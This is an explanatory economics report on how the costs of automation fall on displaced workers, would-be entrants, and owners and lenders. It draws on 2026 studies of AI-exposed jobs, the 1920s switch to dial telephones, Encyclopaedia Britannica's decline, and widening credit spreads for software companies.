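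Slow decline also means fewer layoffs. In an occupation with 1,000 workers, 50 might retire or leave for other work each year. If employers need 30 fewer workers every year, they can hire 20 replacements instead of 50, and nobody has to lose a job. After ten years the occupation has 700 workers. But if employers cut all 300 jobs in one year, 50 people leave by choice and the other 250 are laid off. The gradual cut still hurts people, including some who would otherwise have been hired.

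People who see their occupation declining can also look for other work while they are still earning, and turn down poor offers. Many would have left anyway, since only 29% of all workers in the Swedish study were still in their 1985 occupation by 2013. Among otherwise similar workers, starting in a declining occupation lowered the chance of staying by 11 percentage points. Edin and colleagues also point out that gradual decline does not necessarily damage a local economy the way a mass layoff can.

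### Workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs

The best early evidence on job losses since AI began to spread through offices is the US government's survey of displaced workers, which it runs every two years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers people who lost jobs from 2023 through 2025. About 3.3 million of them had held the job for at least three years, and 66% of that group were working again by January 2026, about the same share as in the previous survey.

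Older workers were much less likely to be back in work:

| Age | Share working again in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 25 to 54 | 72.9% |
| 55 to 64 | 57.3% |
| 65 and over | 38.6% |

Some of those without work had left the labour force, perhaps because they had planned to retire or had given up looking. Jacobson and colleagues found similar losses for older and younger workers, but nobody in their study was older than 56, and they excluded people who never reappeared in the wage records. Their results are therefore weak evidence about people who lose a job at 60 and never find another.

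Among people who lost a full-time job and found another, about 49% were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the survey two years earlier. Even these workers may have lost earnings, because the survey compares their new pay with their old pay, not with what they would have been earning by 2026 if they had kept their jobs.

It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to this. The figure covers displaced workers in every industry. Manufacturing accounted for 19% of the long-serving ones, more than professional and business services. Workers displaced from sales and office occupations, many of which are highly exposed to AI, found new work at about the same rate as other displaced workers. But unemployment among people displaced from professional occupations had risen to 20%.

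An October 2026 Goldman Sachs study, which Lichtenberg reported, used the same survey to look separately at workers who had lost AI-exposed jobs. It covered more than 15,000 people displaced between 2016 and 2025. Those who had lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. These differences are in addition to the usual losses from displacement, since the comparison group had lost jobs too.

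Older workers again had more trouble. Those aged 35 and over took about five weeks longer than other displaced workers to return to full-time work, compared with about three weeks longer for those under 35. The younger group also held fewer temporary jobs in the meantime and were less likely to need a second job alongside the new one.

Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei described the effects as similar in size to those of earlier waves of technology, which the bank had studied using records of individual workers going back to 1979. Workers who lost jobs to technology had slower growth in real earnings than other displaced workers for years afterwards and remained more likely to become unemployed again. Over ten years, young, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much as the others. People who had spent less time in the lost job also did better, probably because their skills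 were less tied to one occupation.

It is too early to say whether education and city life will protect workers from AI in the same way, as Goldman acknowledged. Studies of displaced workers have found conflicting effects of education. Manning and Aguirre cite one study in which people with a bachelor's degree took a 20% pay cut after displacement, compared with 3% for people who had not finished high school, and another in which more educated workers lost less. A graduate may find work more easily but also have a higher salary to lose.

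The result for unemployment after a year is especially uncertain. The survey took place in January 2026, so only people who lost their jobs at the very start of 2025 could have been followed for a full year.

Losing an exposed job doesn't prove that AI was responsible. If an accounting firm goes bankrupt because a partner stole from it, its accountants count as displaced from AI-exposed jobs. Survey respondents report why each job ended, but an employer can close or abolish a post with or without AI. The end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom might also explain why exposed workers take longer to find a job. Conversely, a worker who did lose her job to AI would be in the comparison group if researchers had rated her occupation as less exposed.

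## Current workers and those not yet hired

Studies of displaced workers cover people who had a job and lost it. But an employer can also shrink its workforce by not replacing people who leave, and then the loss falls on entrants who would have taken their first jobs there. An entrant loses the difference between the job she would have had and the one she finds instead. That loss is hard to measure because nobody records the jobs that employers never offered.

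When American telephone companies replaced operators with dialling, the operators did worse than the young women who entered the labour market later. Early evidence on AI looks different. Hiring of young people has weakened, but there are few signs of extra layoffs.

### How a firm shrinks without layoffs

Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims clerks. Every year 40 of them leave and it hires 40 replacements. The insurer then buys software that lets 60 clerks do all the work. If it hires nobody for a year, it reaches 60 clerks without dismissing anyone.

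If the insurer instead dismisses 40 clerks on the first day, about 16 of them would have left that year anyway, and the other 24 lose jobs they wanted to keep. But 24 of the 60 remaining clerks also leave during the year, and the insurer has to hire entrants to replace them. The choice between layoffs and a hiring freeze therefore decides whether 24 clerks or 24 entrants lose out. In both cases the insurer has only 24 openings a year from then on, so entrants lose 16 openings a year.

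During a hiring freeze, the employer pays clerks it doesn't need until enough of them leave. If only 5% left each year, the insurer would take ten years to get from 100 clerks to 60, and it would probably dismiss some of them rather than wait. Freezes are most practical in jobs that young people take for a year or two.

Each person not yet hired would normally lose less than a dismissed clerk, because she has not built up skills that are useful only in that job. This depends on other employers having similar work to offer her.

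### The switch to dialling

In 1920, telephone operator was the most common job in any single industry for white, American-born women under 20, and about 4% of those who worked were operators. The job paid better than many alternatives, but up to 40% of operators left each year. At that rate, a telephone company could employ some 400 women over ten years to keep 100 positions filled.

Between 1920 and 1940, exchanges serving more than half of the US telephone network switched to automatic equipment, which let callers dial local calls themselves. A company needed two or three years to prepare an exchange, but the changeover took only a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday. Some operators stayed to handle long-distance calls and enquiries.

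Similar cities often switched to dial telephones years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, did so in December 1924, while Lowell, another mid-sized manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to estimate how automation affected young women's employment. They found the dates in AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles, and combined them with complete US census records from 1910 to 1940.

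Their main sample has 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 switched before the 1940 census. They compared the change in young women's employment after a city switched with the change in cities that still used operators. Bigger cities tended to switch first, so the researchers allowed for different trends in cities of different sizes. In the decades before the switch, employment moved similarly in both groups.

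### Young women who came after the operators

The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched. These jobs had employed nearly 2% of young working women at any one time. But because turnover was high, automation may have eliminated what would have been the first job of 10% to 15% of women in some birth cohorts.

Yet young women were about as likely to have a job as before. The share working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, while the share with any job rose by an estimated 0.03 points. The margin of error is fairly wide. A fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs is unlikely, but the 95% confidence interval just includes it.

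Many of the women who might have become operators worked in restaurants and offices instead. Among working women aged 16 to 25, the share working as operators fell by 1.51 percentage points, while the share working as waitresses rose by 0.81 points and the share working as typists, stenographers or secretaries rose by 0.52 points. Office work paid about the same as operating a switchboard, but waitressing paid less. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), which summarizes an earlier version of the research, reported that women aged 19 to 22 found jobs with similar pay, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to take lower-paid ones.

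Across all working women aged 16 to 25, the switch moved employment towards occupations that paid about 1% less. That average includes many women who would never have become operators, so the loss could be much larger for those who would have.

Dialling did not create the new jobs directly. Telephone companies hired few extra young women for other work, and dialling saved less than an hour and a half of calling time a year for each business telephone. Subscribers often paid more after the switch. The cities' populations kept growing, so young women had not simply moved away.

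Feigenbaum and Gross think other employers found new uses for the women telephone companies no longer hired. Newspaper advertisements for typists and waitresses increased by about 20% after a switch to automation, though those for stenographers and secretaries did not. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed such workers before.

This did not happen everywhere. In cities that depended heavily on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, young women's employment tended to fall after the switch. It also fell where the Great Depression was most severe. Feigenbaum and Gross's 2020 working paper found that the effect on employment got steadily worse with the depth of the local slump. Employers may have little reason to create new jobs when they can't sell what the workers would produce.

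### Operators who already had the job

Following the operators themselves was difficult because many changed their surname when they married, and historians could not find them in the next census. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from FamilySearch, a genealogy website whose users had often linked an ancestor's records from before and after her marriage. This let them follow more than 27,000 operators for ten years. They compared each operator, where possible, with working women of a similar age and background from the same neighbourhood, and then compared the results in cities that had switched with those in cities that had not.

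Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone-company operators, a drop of roughly a third from the usual rate. They were also about 4 points less likely to be working at all. The drop in employment was largest, at about 7 points, for women who had been over 25 at the start.

Operators who still worked were about 10 percentage points more likely than comparable operators in other cities to have moved to a lower-paid occupation, and their occupations paid about 5% less on average. Older operators were more likely to have moved away, a further burden that employment and pay figures don't measure.

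These averages probably understate the harm to women who had wanted a career at the switchboard. Only about 41% of the women in the sample, including the comparison women, were working ten years later, and many would have quit when they married whether or not their exchange was automated. The census was also taken only once a decade, so it misses operators who spent a year out of work and then recovered.

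In a 1933 report for the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor, Ethel Best surveyed 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked in other industries, which leaves about a third without work. Many of those with jobs had spent time unemployed and then earned less than before. The telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find work for the operators, whose losses might otherwise have been worse.

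People not yet hired had more chance to adjust. Because each switch took years to prepare and local newspapers reported on it, a girl still at school could learn to type instead. An operator of 30 had already spent years learning a job that was about to disappear, and had to compete with younger women for office work.

### Young workers in American payroll data

The most closely watched evidence on AI and people entering the workforce comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups using an AI model's ratings of their exposure to AI.

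Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups. It rose by about 10% in the other three. The headline result compares the two:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

Employment of young people in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept up with less exposed occupations, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that a fifth of the jobs disappeared.

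Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. The youngest workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the total. Employment across all ages still grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

Firms seem to have adjusted by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing more of them. The share of young workers leaving exposed jobs each year fell by at least as much as in the least exposed occupations, while a gap in hiring opened up after 2022. Base pay changed little, although the data leave out bonuses and stock, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

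Layoffs may still be affecting some workers, since Hyman and colleagues found that unemployment claims in California stayed high among college-educated people from exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to separate occupations where it mostly does tasks for the user from those where it mostly assists. Young people's employment fell in occupations where AI did more of the tasks itself, but assistance was not linked to a similar decline. This makes AI a more plausible cause, though other differences between the occupations could still explain the decline.

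### Other explanations for the gap

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Either could have reduced hiring even without AI. Remote work could also have reduced the hiring of beginners, if managers find it harder to train them outside the office.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations at firms with records going back to 2018. They compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with occupations in the least exposed fifth that were similar in their sensitivity to interest rates, use of remote work or share of graduates.

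| Differences the comparison allows for | Relative change in employment at ages 22 to 25, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference. Occupations sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, so higher rates should have hurt the less exposed group more. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

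The overhiring explanation also looks weak on its own. Excluding computer occupations hardly changes the gap, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. The role of remote work is more disputed. Using online professional profiles and job adverts, the economists Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as the payroll data allowed and still found a decline linked to AI exposure.

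Education is the most serious problem for the study. Allowing for the share of graduates halves the estimate, and with all three factors included it is no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be good at the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data can't be used to tell which is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. But among occupations that employ few graduates, the exposed ones also shrank relative to the others, so education is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

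The trends before ChatGPT are another reason for caution. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, then fell by about 30. Some of that fall was a return to normal, but their relative employment was back to roughly its 2018–19 level by November 2022 and kept falling for more than three years. A temporary hiring boom would not explain the later decline, but a longer-running problem for young office workers might.

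The gap may also be smaller outside ADP's clients. In a national Census Bureau survey, the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The survey estimate is not statistically different from zero. The two estimates are close for professional, information and financial services and differ most in education, health and public administration. Young people whom ADP's clients did not hire might have found similar work at other firms, particularly new ones, which the main sample excludes.

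Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused. That seems right for the 19% figure, because the evidence that young people are getting fewer jobs in exposed occupations at these firms is much stronger than the evidence for how much of the shortfall is due to AI.

### What Nordic records show

Studies based on national records in Denmark and Norway have found much smaller effects or none. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official employment records. Most employers in exposed occupations had started to encourage or organise chatbot use, and workers reported being more productive. But earnings and hours had not changed for individual workers or for whole workplaces, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out average effects larger than 2% two years after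 ChatGPT's release.

This is good evidence against a large fall in total work. It is weaker evidence about entrants, since a workplace that hires an experienced analyst instead of a graduate may record the same total hours. It also covers a period that ended well before the latest American data.

*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses records of all private-sector employment in Norway up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 0.3% in the least exposed. These figures cover workers of all ages, and the American payroll data also show only a small difference when all ages are combined. The Norwegian and American results therefore conflict less than the headlines suggest.

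Swedish evidence is closer to the American pattern. An article in ProMarket reports that employers with high AI exposure are filling fewer junior jobs but not laying off many junior staff. Swedish employment protection follows a last-in, first-out principle, which limits whom an employer can dismiss, so slower hiring may be the easier way to shrink. But the law can't be the only reason, because hiring also slowed in the United States, where employers have more freedom to dismiss people. A study by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms, also described in ProMarket, found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, mainly through slower hiring, while senior employment hardly changed.

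### Why displaced young workers can do better while entrants do worse

Goldman Sachs found that younger workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs returned to full-time work sooner than older ones, and its economist Pierfrancesco Mei called this encouraging for recent graduates. The finding covers different people from the payroll data, so the two don't necessarily conflict. As Lichtenberg pointed out, Goldman's figures include only people who lost a job. They leave out graduates who have never been hired, however long they have been looking.

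The two groups may also compete for the same jobs. A 27-year-old analyst who loses her job has a few years' experience and a reference from an employer. If she applies for a junior post, she may get it ahead of someone who has just graduated. The survey of displaced workers would count her as quickly re-employed but would not include the graduate who missed out.

Some of that loss should show up as unemployment among recent graduates, but Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise relative to other groups in summer 2026. Graduates might be finding other work, as the young women of the 1920s did. But an accounting graduate who serves coffee counts as employed, and someone who stays at university because she can't find a job usually doesn't count as unemployed.

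### Whether entrants find equal work elsewhere

In the payroll sample, growth in less exposed occupations has made up for most of the young workers' losses. The decline in exposed jobs took about 6 percentage points off total employment at ages 22 to 25, but the total fell by only about 2%. Employment in every older age group grew over the same period, by as much as 11%.

Most of that offsetting growth may have had nothing to do with young people switching to other work. If many had switched, employment in less exposed occupations should have grown faster for young people than for older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found growth of 5% to 16% across age groups, with no clear pattern by age. The comparison is imperfect because the sample has too few shops, restaurants and small firms, where some of these young people may be working.

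The operators' case is also less reassuring because it involved a much smaller share of young workers. Telephone companies employed about 4% of young working women in the group the researchers studied, whereas the two most exposed groups of occupations accounted for 57% of employment at ages 22 to 25 in the payroll sample when ChatGPT appeared. AI won't necessarily replace most of those jobs, but the modern equivalent of the typing and office work that absorbed would-be operators is also highly exposed.

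Young people can respond by preparing for different work. Lichtenberg reported Goldman's finding that college students are increasingly choosing subjects that lead to less exposed, faster-growing jobs. This helps an 18-year-old more than someone who has just finished a degree in an exposed field.

A better test would follow everyone who finishes school or college in a given year, including those who don't find work. Researchers could compare graduates in the same subject in places where local employers adopted AI early and late, much as Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities. They would need to record employment, pay and occupation for at least five or ten years. If the groups earned similar amounts, entrants would have found comparable work elsewhere. If those in early-adopting places were just as likely to have a job but earned less, they would have suffered a loss that does not appear in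 layoff or unemployment figures.

This comparison, like others of its kind, would miss a decline that hit graduates everywhere equally. The researchers would therefore also have to compare earnings with those of earlier graduating classes, allowing for the state of the economy when each class started looking for work.

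## Owners and lenders: encyclopedias and software companies

Displaced workers lose pay month by month, as do people who never get the jobs they would otherwise have had. Owners and lenders can lose many years' income in a day, because the price of a company's shares or loans falls as soon as investors expect less money from them. The University of Chicago suffered this kind of capital loss, through the charity that owned Encyclopaedia Britannica, when families stopped buying printed encyclopedias. In early 2026 investors began charging more to lend to software companies, whose products AI might replace in a similar way.

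### Shareholders first, then lenders

Suppose a software company makes $10 million a year for its investors, who expect that to continue for twenty years. At a discount rate of 8%, the present value of those profits is $98 million, or roughly $100 million. The company owes its lenders $60 million, so its shares are worth roughly $40 million.

Investors then decide that customers will switch to an AI product after five years. Five years of the same profits are worth about $40 million, so the company has lost 60% of its value while it still has all its customers and staff.

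Lenders have a claim on the company ahead of its shareholders, who therefore lose their whole $40 million. The lenders lose the other $20 million, but not equally. Secured lenders can take particular assets, such as a building or a patent, if the company doesn't pay. Unsecured lenders share whatever is left. If the company owes $35 million to secured lenders and $25 million to unsecured ones, the claims are worth:

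| Company's value, $ million | Shareholders | Unsecured lenders | Secured lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 25 | 35 |
| 80 | 20 | 25 | 35 |
| 60 | 0 | 25 | 35 |
| 40 | 0 | 5 | 35 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Debt magnifies shareholders' losses. If debt equals 60 percent of a company's value and that value falls by a fifth, the shares lose half their value and the lenders lose nothing.

In practice, shares usually keep some value as long as investors might be wrong about the AI product. Secured lenders can also lose money earlier than the table suggests, because their protection depends on what the assets they can seize are worth, and Payne-Mann and Sloan's estimates imply that software and brands sell for very little when a company closes. Bankruptcy also costs money. If lawyers and administrators take $3 million of the last $40 million, the unsecured lenders get $2 million instead of $5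 million.

Lenders may also wait years to find out how much they have lost, because a loan can lose much of its value long before the borrower misses a payment. The company's profit of $10 million a year covers the $6 million it owes in annual interest, at 10% on its $60 million debt. But when the $60 million falls due, five years of profits will add up to only $50 million before interest, and nobody will make a new loan to a company whose customers are about to leave.

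Most lenders are using other people's money, so their losses fall on others. Suppose savers put $100 million into a fund, which borrows another $50 million from a bank and lends the whole $150 million to companies. If the loans lose 10% of their value, or $15 million, the savers lose 15% and the bank loses nothing. The savers are in the same position as the shareholders in the table.

### What Britannica's owner lost

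Encyclopaedia Britannica sold its books through its own salespeople, who visited families at home. The Los Angeles Times' *Britannica Gives In and Gets Online* put the company's peak in 1989, with revenue of $650 million and a sales force of 2,300. Govindarajan and Kopallé's *Encyclopædia Britannica (C)* (2002) gives the same year for the sales force but 1990 for the revenue. The later date for revenue is more likely, because Martin and Uhle's *Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc* reports that revenue had grown every year since 1974, except 1980, before peaking in 1990.

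Britannica's decline began before Microsoft released Encarta. A recession had hurt sales in the early 1990s, and other CD-ROM encyclopedias were on the market. Britannica sold 117,000 sets in 1990 and 51,000 in 1994, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Britannica for Sale*. Its revenue had fallen to $453 million by 1994 and to half its 1990 level by 1996.

In May 1995, after three years of losses, the company hired an investment bank to find a buyer. The Los Angeles Times' *OTHER NEWS* (1995) reported that executives familiar with the plan thought the company could sell for up to $500 million. Microsoft and several media companies turned it down. That December, a group led by the investor Jacob Safra agreed to buy all the shares. The sale closed in early 1996, so accounts give both years.

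Neither side disclosed the price. Martin and Uhle give a reported figure of $135 million, less than half the company's estimated value. If both figures are right, the estimated value was above $270 million and the seller received more than $135 million less than that. Executives had hoped for $500 million, which is $365 million above the reported price, but that figure was a sales pitch rather than an offer.

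The seller was the William Benton Foundation, a charity named after the advertising executive who had bought control of Britannica in the 1940s. His family gave the foundation the shares in 1980, hoping to protect the company from takeover. The foundation's sole beneficiary was the University of Chicago (*Britannica sold by Benton Foundation*, University of Chicago Chronicle, 1996). The loss therefore fell on the university, which could expect less money from the foundation, rather than on wealthy shareholders.

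Britannica apparently never went bankrupt, though some accounts say it did. When a reader made that claim in a comment on Digitopoly's *Encyclopedia Britannica Folds Its Hand with Class* (2012), a blog post by the economist Shane Greenstein, company spokesman Tom Panelas replied that it had not declared bankruptcy in 1996 "or at any other time". The terms of the sale support him. Owners of a bankrupt company usually get little or nothing until its lenders have been paid, but the foundation sold all its shares for what was reportedly a substantial sum. The loss seems to have fallen on the owner and not on lenders, as in the upper rows of the table.

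Safra bore any further losses after the sale. He spent heavily on a free website, which crashed when it opened in 1999. A year later, a fifth of its staff were laid off. Britannica stopped printing its books in 2012, but that probably cost its owner little, since a buyer in 1996 could already see that the books were in decline. A capital loss falls on whoever owns the asset when expectations change. If the foundation had sold in 1990, the buyer would have borne the loss instead.

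### What happened to the salespeople

The sellers' income fell well before they lost their jobs. They earned $500 to $600 in commission on each set, according to *How Encyclopedia Britannica Was Blown To Bits* (Capitalism Magazine, 2000), an excerpt from a book by the management consultants Philip Evans and Thomas Wurster. At $550 a set, total commissions would have fallen from about $64 million in 1990 to $28 million in 1994. Those who stayed had much less to share, and many others probably quit, so a count of layoffs would have missed both losses.

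While the company was still looking for a buyer, it announced that it would close more than 70% of its 91 US sales offices and lay off several dozen employees. Safra then cut over 120 people, including many senior managers. Soon afterwards he closed the home sales operation, and 140 employees and 300 independent contractors lost their work. Those 440 people are less than a fifth of the 2,300 salespeople in 1989, which suggests that most had already gone. However, the 1989 figure may include sellers outside the United States.

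The contractors were in a worse position than the employees because American unemployment insurance generally doesn't cover independent contractors. Taxpayers and employers would therefore have absorbed less of the contractors' loss. Nobody seems to have tracked what any of the sellers earned afterwards.

Two years later, Britannica also stopped selling door to door in Britain. *Books aren't dead. But 32-volume encyclopaedias are* (Garner, 1998) reported that the company was laying off its last 70 door-to-door sellers there. It no longer needed them because customers could buy its CD-ROMs in ordinary shops. Britannica expected to sell 80,000 CD-ROMs in Britain that year, at £125 each, and 4,000 printed sets. At list prices, the discs would bring in about £10 million and the sets less than £4 million, even though the most popular set cost £945.

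By 1999 Britannica had about 350 staff, nearly 200 of them in editorial jobs. Editors kept their jobs more often than salespeople because the text was still useful on a disc or a website. The company also hired people to sell advertising on its new site, a job it had never needed before, but there is no sign that they came from the old sales force.

### Whether better managers could have prevented the loss

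Britannica's managers are usually described as complacent, but they may have seen the threat from CD-ROM encyclopedias and been unable to agree on a response. Evans and Wurster wrote that, judging by how little the executives did, they at first seemed to regard the CD-ROMs as toys. The executives had some reason to, since Microsoft had bought the text of Encarta from Funk & Wagnalls, a cheap encyclopedia that supermarkets sold as a promotion.

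In *The Reference Wars*, Greenstein (2017) used new source material from Britannica and Microsoft and concluded that Britannica's managers understood the threat and had the technical skill to respond. Their problem was that the old and new businesses interfered with each other. He had already developed this idea with Bresnahan and Henderson in *Schumpeterian competition within computing markets and organizational diseconomies of scope*, a study of how leading computing firms dealt with the arrival of the personal computer and the web browser. An organisational diseconomy of scope means that two lines of business do worse inside one company than they would apart, for example because both depend on the same brand or sales team but need it to do different things.

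At Britannica the conflict was over the sales force. A set that sold for $1,500 cost about $250 to produce and up to $600 in commission, which left $650 for editors, offices and profit. A CD-ROM cost about $1.50 to make, and Britannica eventually charged $85 for it, too little to pay a salesperson a $500 commission. At that price, the company would have had to sell almost eight discs to make up for one lost set, or more once shops had taken their share.

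When the company prepared a CD-ROM of the Britannica, the sales force revolted. Executives then gave the disc free to people who bought the books and charged everyone else $995. That protected commissions for a while but priced the disc far above Encarta. The price fell to $200 in 1995 and $85 in 1998. By then the in-home sales force was gone in the United States and would soon be gone in Britain.

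The company's record fits Greenstein's explanation better than simple complacency. Britannica offered an electronic version to business customers in 1981. Its subsidiary Compton's released a CD-ROM encyclopedia in 1989, four years before Encarta, and Britannica was online by 1994, earlier than its rivals. Microsoft had approached Britannica in the 1980s about using its text, and Panelas told the Los Angeles Times that the company refused because a CD-ROM threatened revenue from direct sales. Book sales were still growing at the time, so the decision made sense for that year's profits. In 1994 Britannica was so short of cash that it sold Compton's, its most promising digital business.

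The two accounts disagree mainly about how early the managers understood what was happening. Evans and Wurster also describe the sales force's revolt, and they agree that a company with an established business finds it harder to adopt a product that would destroy that business.

More importantly for the foundation, there was little money to save. By about 2000, dollar sales of all encyclopedias had fallen to a tenth of their 1990 level. A separate company selling discs might have kept more customers, and a quicker response might have raised Britannica's sale price. But even a company that won every CD-ROM customer could not have earned what Britannica had earned from books.

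### Encarta closed too

Microsoft won that market but made much less money than it had hoped. It once thought it could charge $1,000 to $2,000 for a CD-ROM encyclopedia, according to The Rumpus' *The Story of Encarta* (2009). By the time Encarta was ready, the going price was $395. Compton's undercut that, and Microsoft then undercut Compton's by charging $99. Computer makers gave many copies away with new machines. Encarta's sales peaked in 2000 and then declined slowly. Wikipedia, which is free and written by volunteers, took most of what remained, and Microsoft closed Encarta in 2009.

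Encarta's closure cost Microsoft's shareholders very little, because the encyclopedia was a tiny part of a company that made its money from Windows and office software. Microsoft had also used Encarta to help sell computers running Windows. By contrast, all of the Benton Foundation's shares were in one publisher.

Most of what Britannica's owner and sellers lost was money that customers kept or spent elsewhere. A family that bought Encarta for $99 instead of a $1,500 set had $1,401 left over. But Evans and Wurster argue that Britannica's real competitor was the home computer, which cost about as much as a set of books and appealed to the same parents. Families who bought a computer instead saved nothing, since their money went to computer makers and Microsoft, but they got a machine that did more than look things up. It may easily have been more useful to them than the books, since Britannica's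 own research had found that the typical owner opened the encyclopedia less than once a year.

Encarta destroyed the printed encyclopedia business but captured little of its revenue, like the AI competitor to tax preparers that charges $20 a return. An AI company could likewise destroy a software firm's business and capture little of its revenue if rivals or free models soon undercut the AI company's prices.

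### Lenders to software companies in 2026

Many software companies have borrowed heavily through leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt or a weak credit rating. US leveraged loans totaled about $1.5 trillion at the end of 2025. The borrower pays a benchmark interest rate, which moves with central bank rates, plus a fixed margin for the risk of default. Investors trade these loans, and the spread is the return above the benchmark that they demand.

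Between November 2025 and April 2026, the average spread on these loans rose moderately. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) attributed the rise to the large number of software companies among the borrowers. Spreads on risky technology companies' bonds also widened more than those on other risky bonds, which hardly changed overall.

A higher spread lowers the value of loans that investors already hold. If a $100 loan with five years left pays four percentage points over the benchmark and new buyers want five, it pays $1 a year less than they require. At 9% interest, five years of that shortfall is worth $3.89 today, so the loan's price drops to about $96. A fund that sells the loan takes that loss at once, but one that holds it to maturity gets its $100 back if the borrower can pay.

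The software company's shareholders lose as well. If the company has to replace a $60 million loan, one extra percentage point of interest costs it $600,000 a year. Because lenders are paid before shareholders, news that makes lenders nervous will usually reduce the value of the shares by a larger percentage than the value of the loans.

This credit scare was mild compared with earlier ones. The average leveraged-loan spread was still below its median since 2009, and forecasts based on market prices put companies' chance of defaulting within a year near the bottom of its historical range. Investors could still have been seriously worried about AI, because a software company might easily pay its interest this year but be unable to refinance its debt in 2030.

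### Telling fear of AI from high interest rates

Higher interest rates also reduce what a company is worth. If investors discount the software company's profits at 11% instead of 8%, twenty years of profits are worth $80 million instead of $98 million, even if the company loses no customers to AI. Analysts have to separate the effect of interest rates from the effect of AI to find out how much of a loss is due to AI.

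Spreads help distinguish the effect of higher interest rates from problems specific to software. When the benchmark rate rises, a floating-rate borrower pays the lender more, so the loan's value hardly changes. The spread should rise only if lenders also become more worried about being repaid. Higher rates can cause that worry by raising borrowers' interest bills, but they do so for indebted companies in every industry. If spreads widen mainly for software companies, the cause is more likely to be something particular to software.

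The timing in early 2026 supports the same conclusion. Yields on US government debt rose only modestly while software borrowers' spreads widened, so higher rates probably explain little of the increase in spreads. AI is an obvious explanation for the rest, but lenders might have turned against software companies anyway, because many had taken out large loans when rates were low and investors expected fast growth.

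Later in the year the two causes became harder to separate, because any fall in the price of a software company's debt could reflect both. By November 2026 central banks around the world were raising interest rates in response to higher energy prices, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described rising borrowing costs worldwide and continuing weaknesses in risky lending.

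Some of the strain also predates the fear of AI. Private credit, in which funds lend directly to companies instead of going through a bank or a public market, has grown quickly and mostly charges floating rates. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that at the end of 2024, over a year before the spreads widened, more than 40% of companies borrowing this way had negative cash flow from their operations, as PYMNTS's *IMF Warns of Vulnerabilities in the Private Lending Industry* reported. The IMF named health care as well as software as a weak spot. Rising interest and wages are a more plausible reason than AI for a chain of clinics to fall behind on its debts, so a default in private credit is not by itself a sign that AI is replacing anyone.

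The Federal Reserve found much the same division in May 2026. Most large companies could comfortably pay their interest, but riskier companies with floating-rate loans were less able to. The IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East* (2026) lists private credit among the vulnerabilities that are growing but may be less urgent than high government debt.

### The savers behind private credit

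In early 2026, savers in private credit funds began asking for their money back, and several of the largest funds blocked or limited withdrawals. Withdrawals moderately exceeded new investment in the first quarter. The Federal Reserve called the risk from further requests "limited and manageable" but warned that some borrowers might find it harder to get loans, according to Gulf Times' *Fed sees private credit redemptions as ‘manageable’ risks* (2026).

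*美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the Federal Reserve's November report, described recent price falls in business development companies, US funds that lend to businesses and often sell their shares to the public. In the autumn, funds were still limiting withdrawals, and more money was leaving than coming in.

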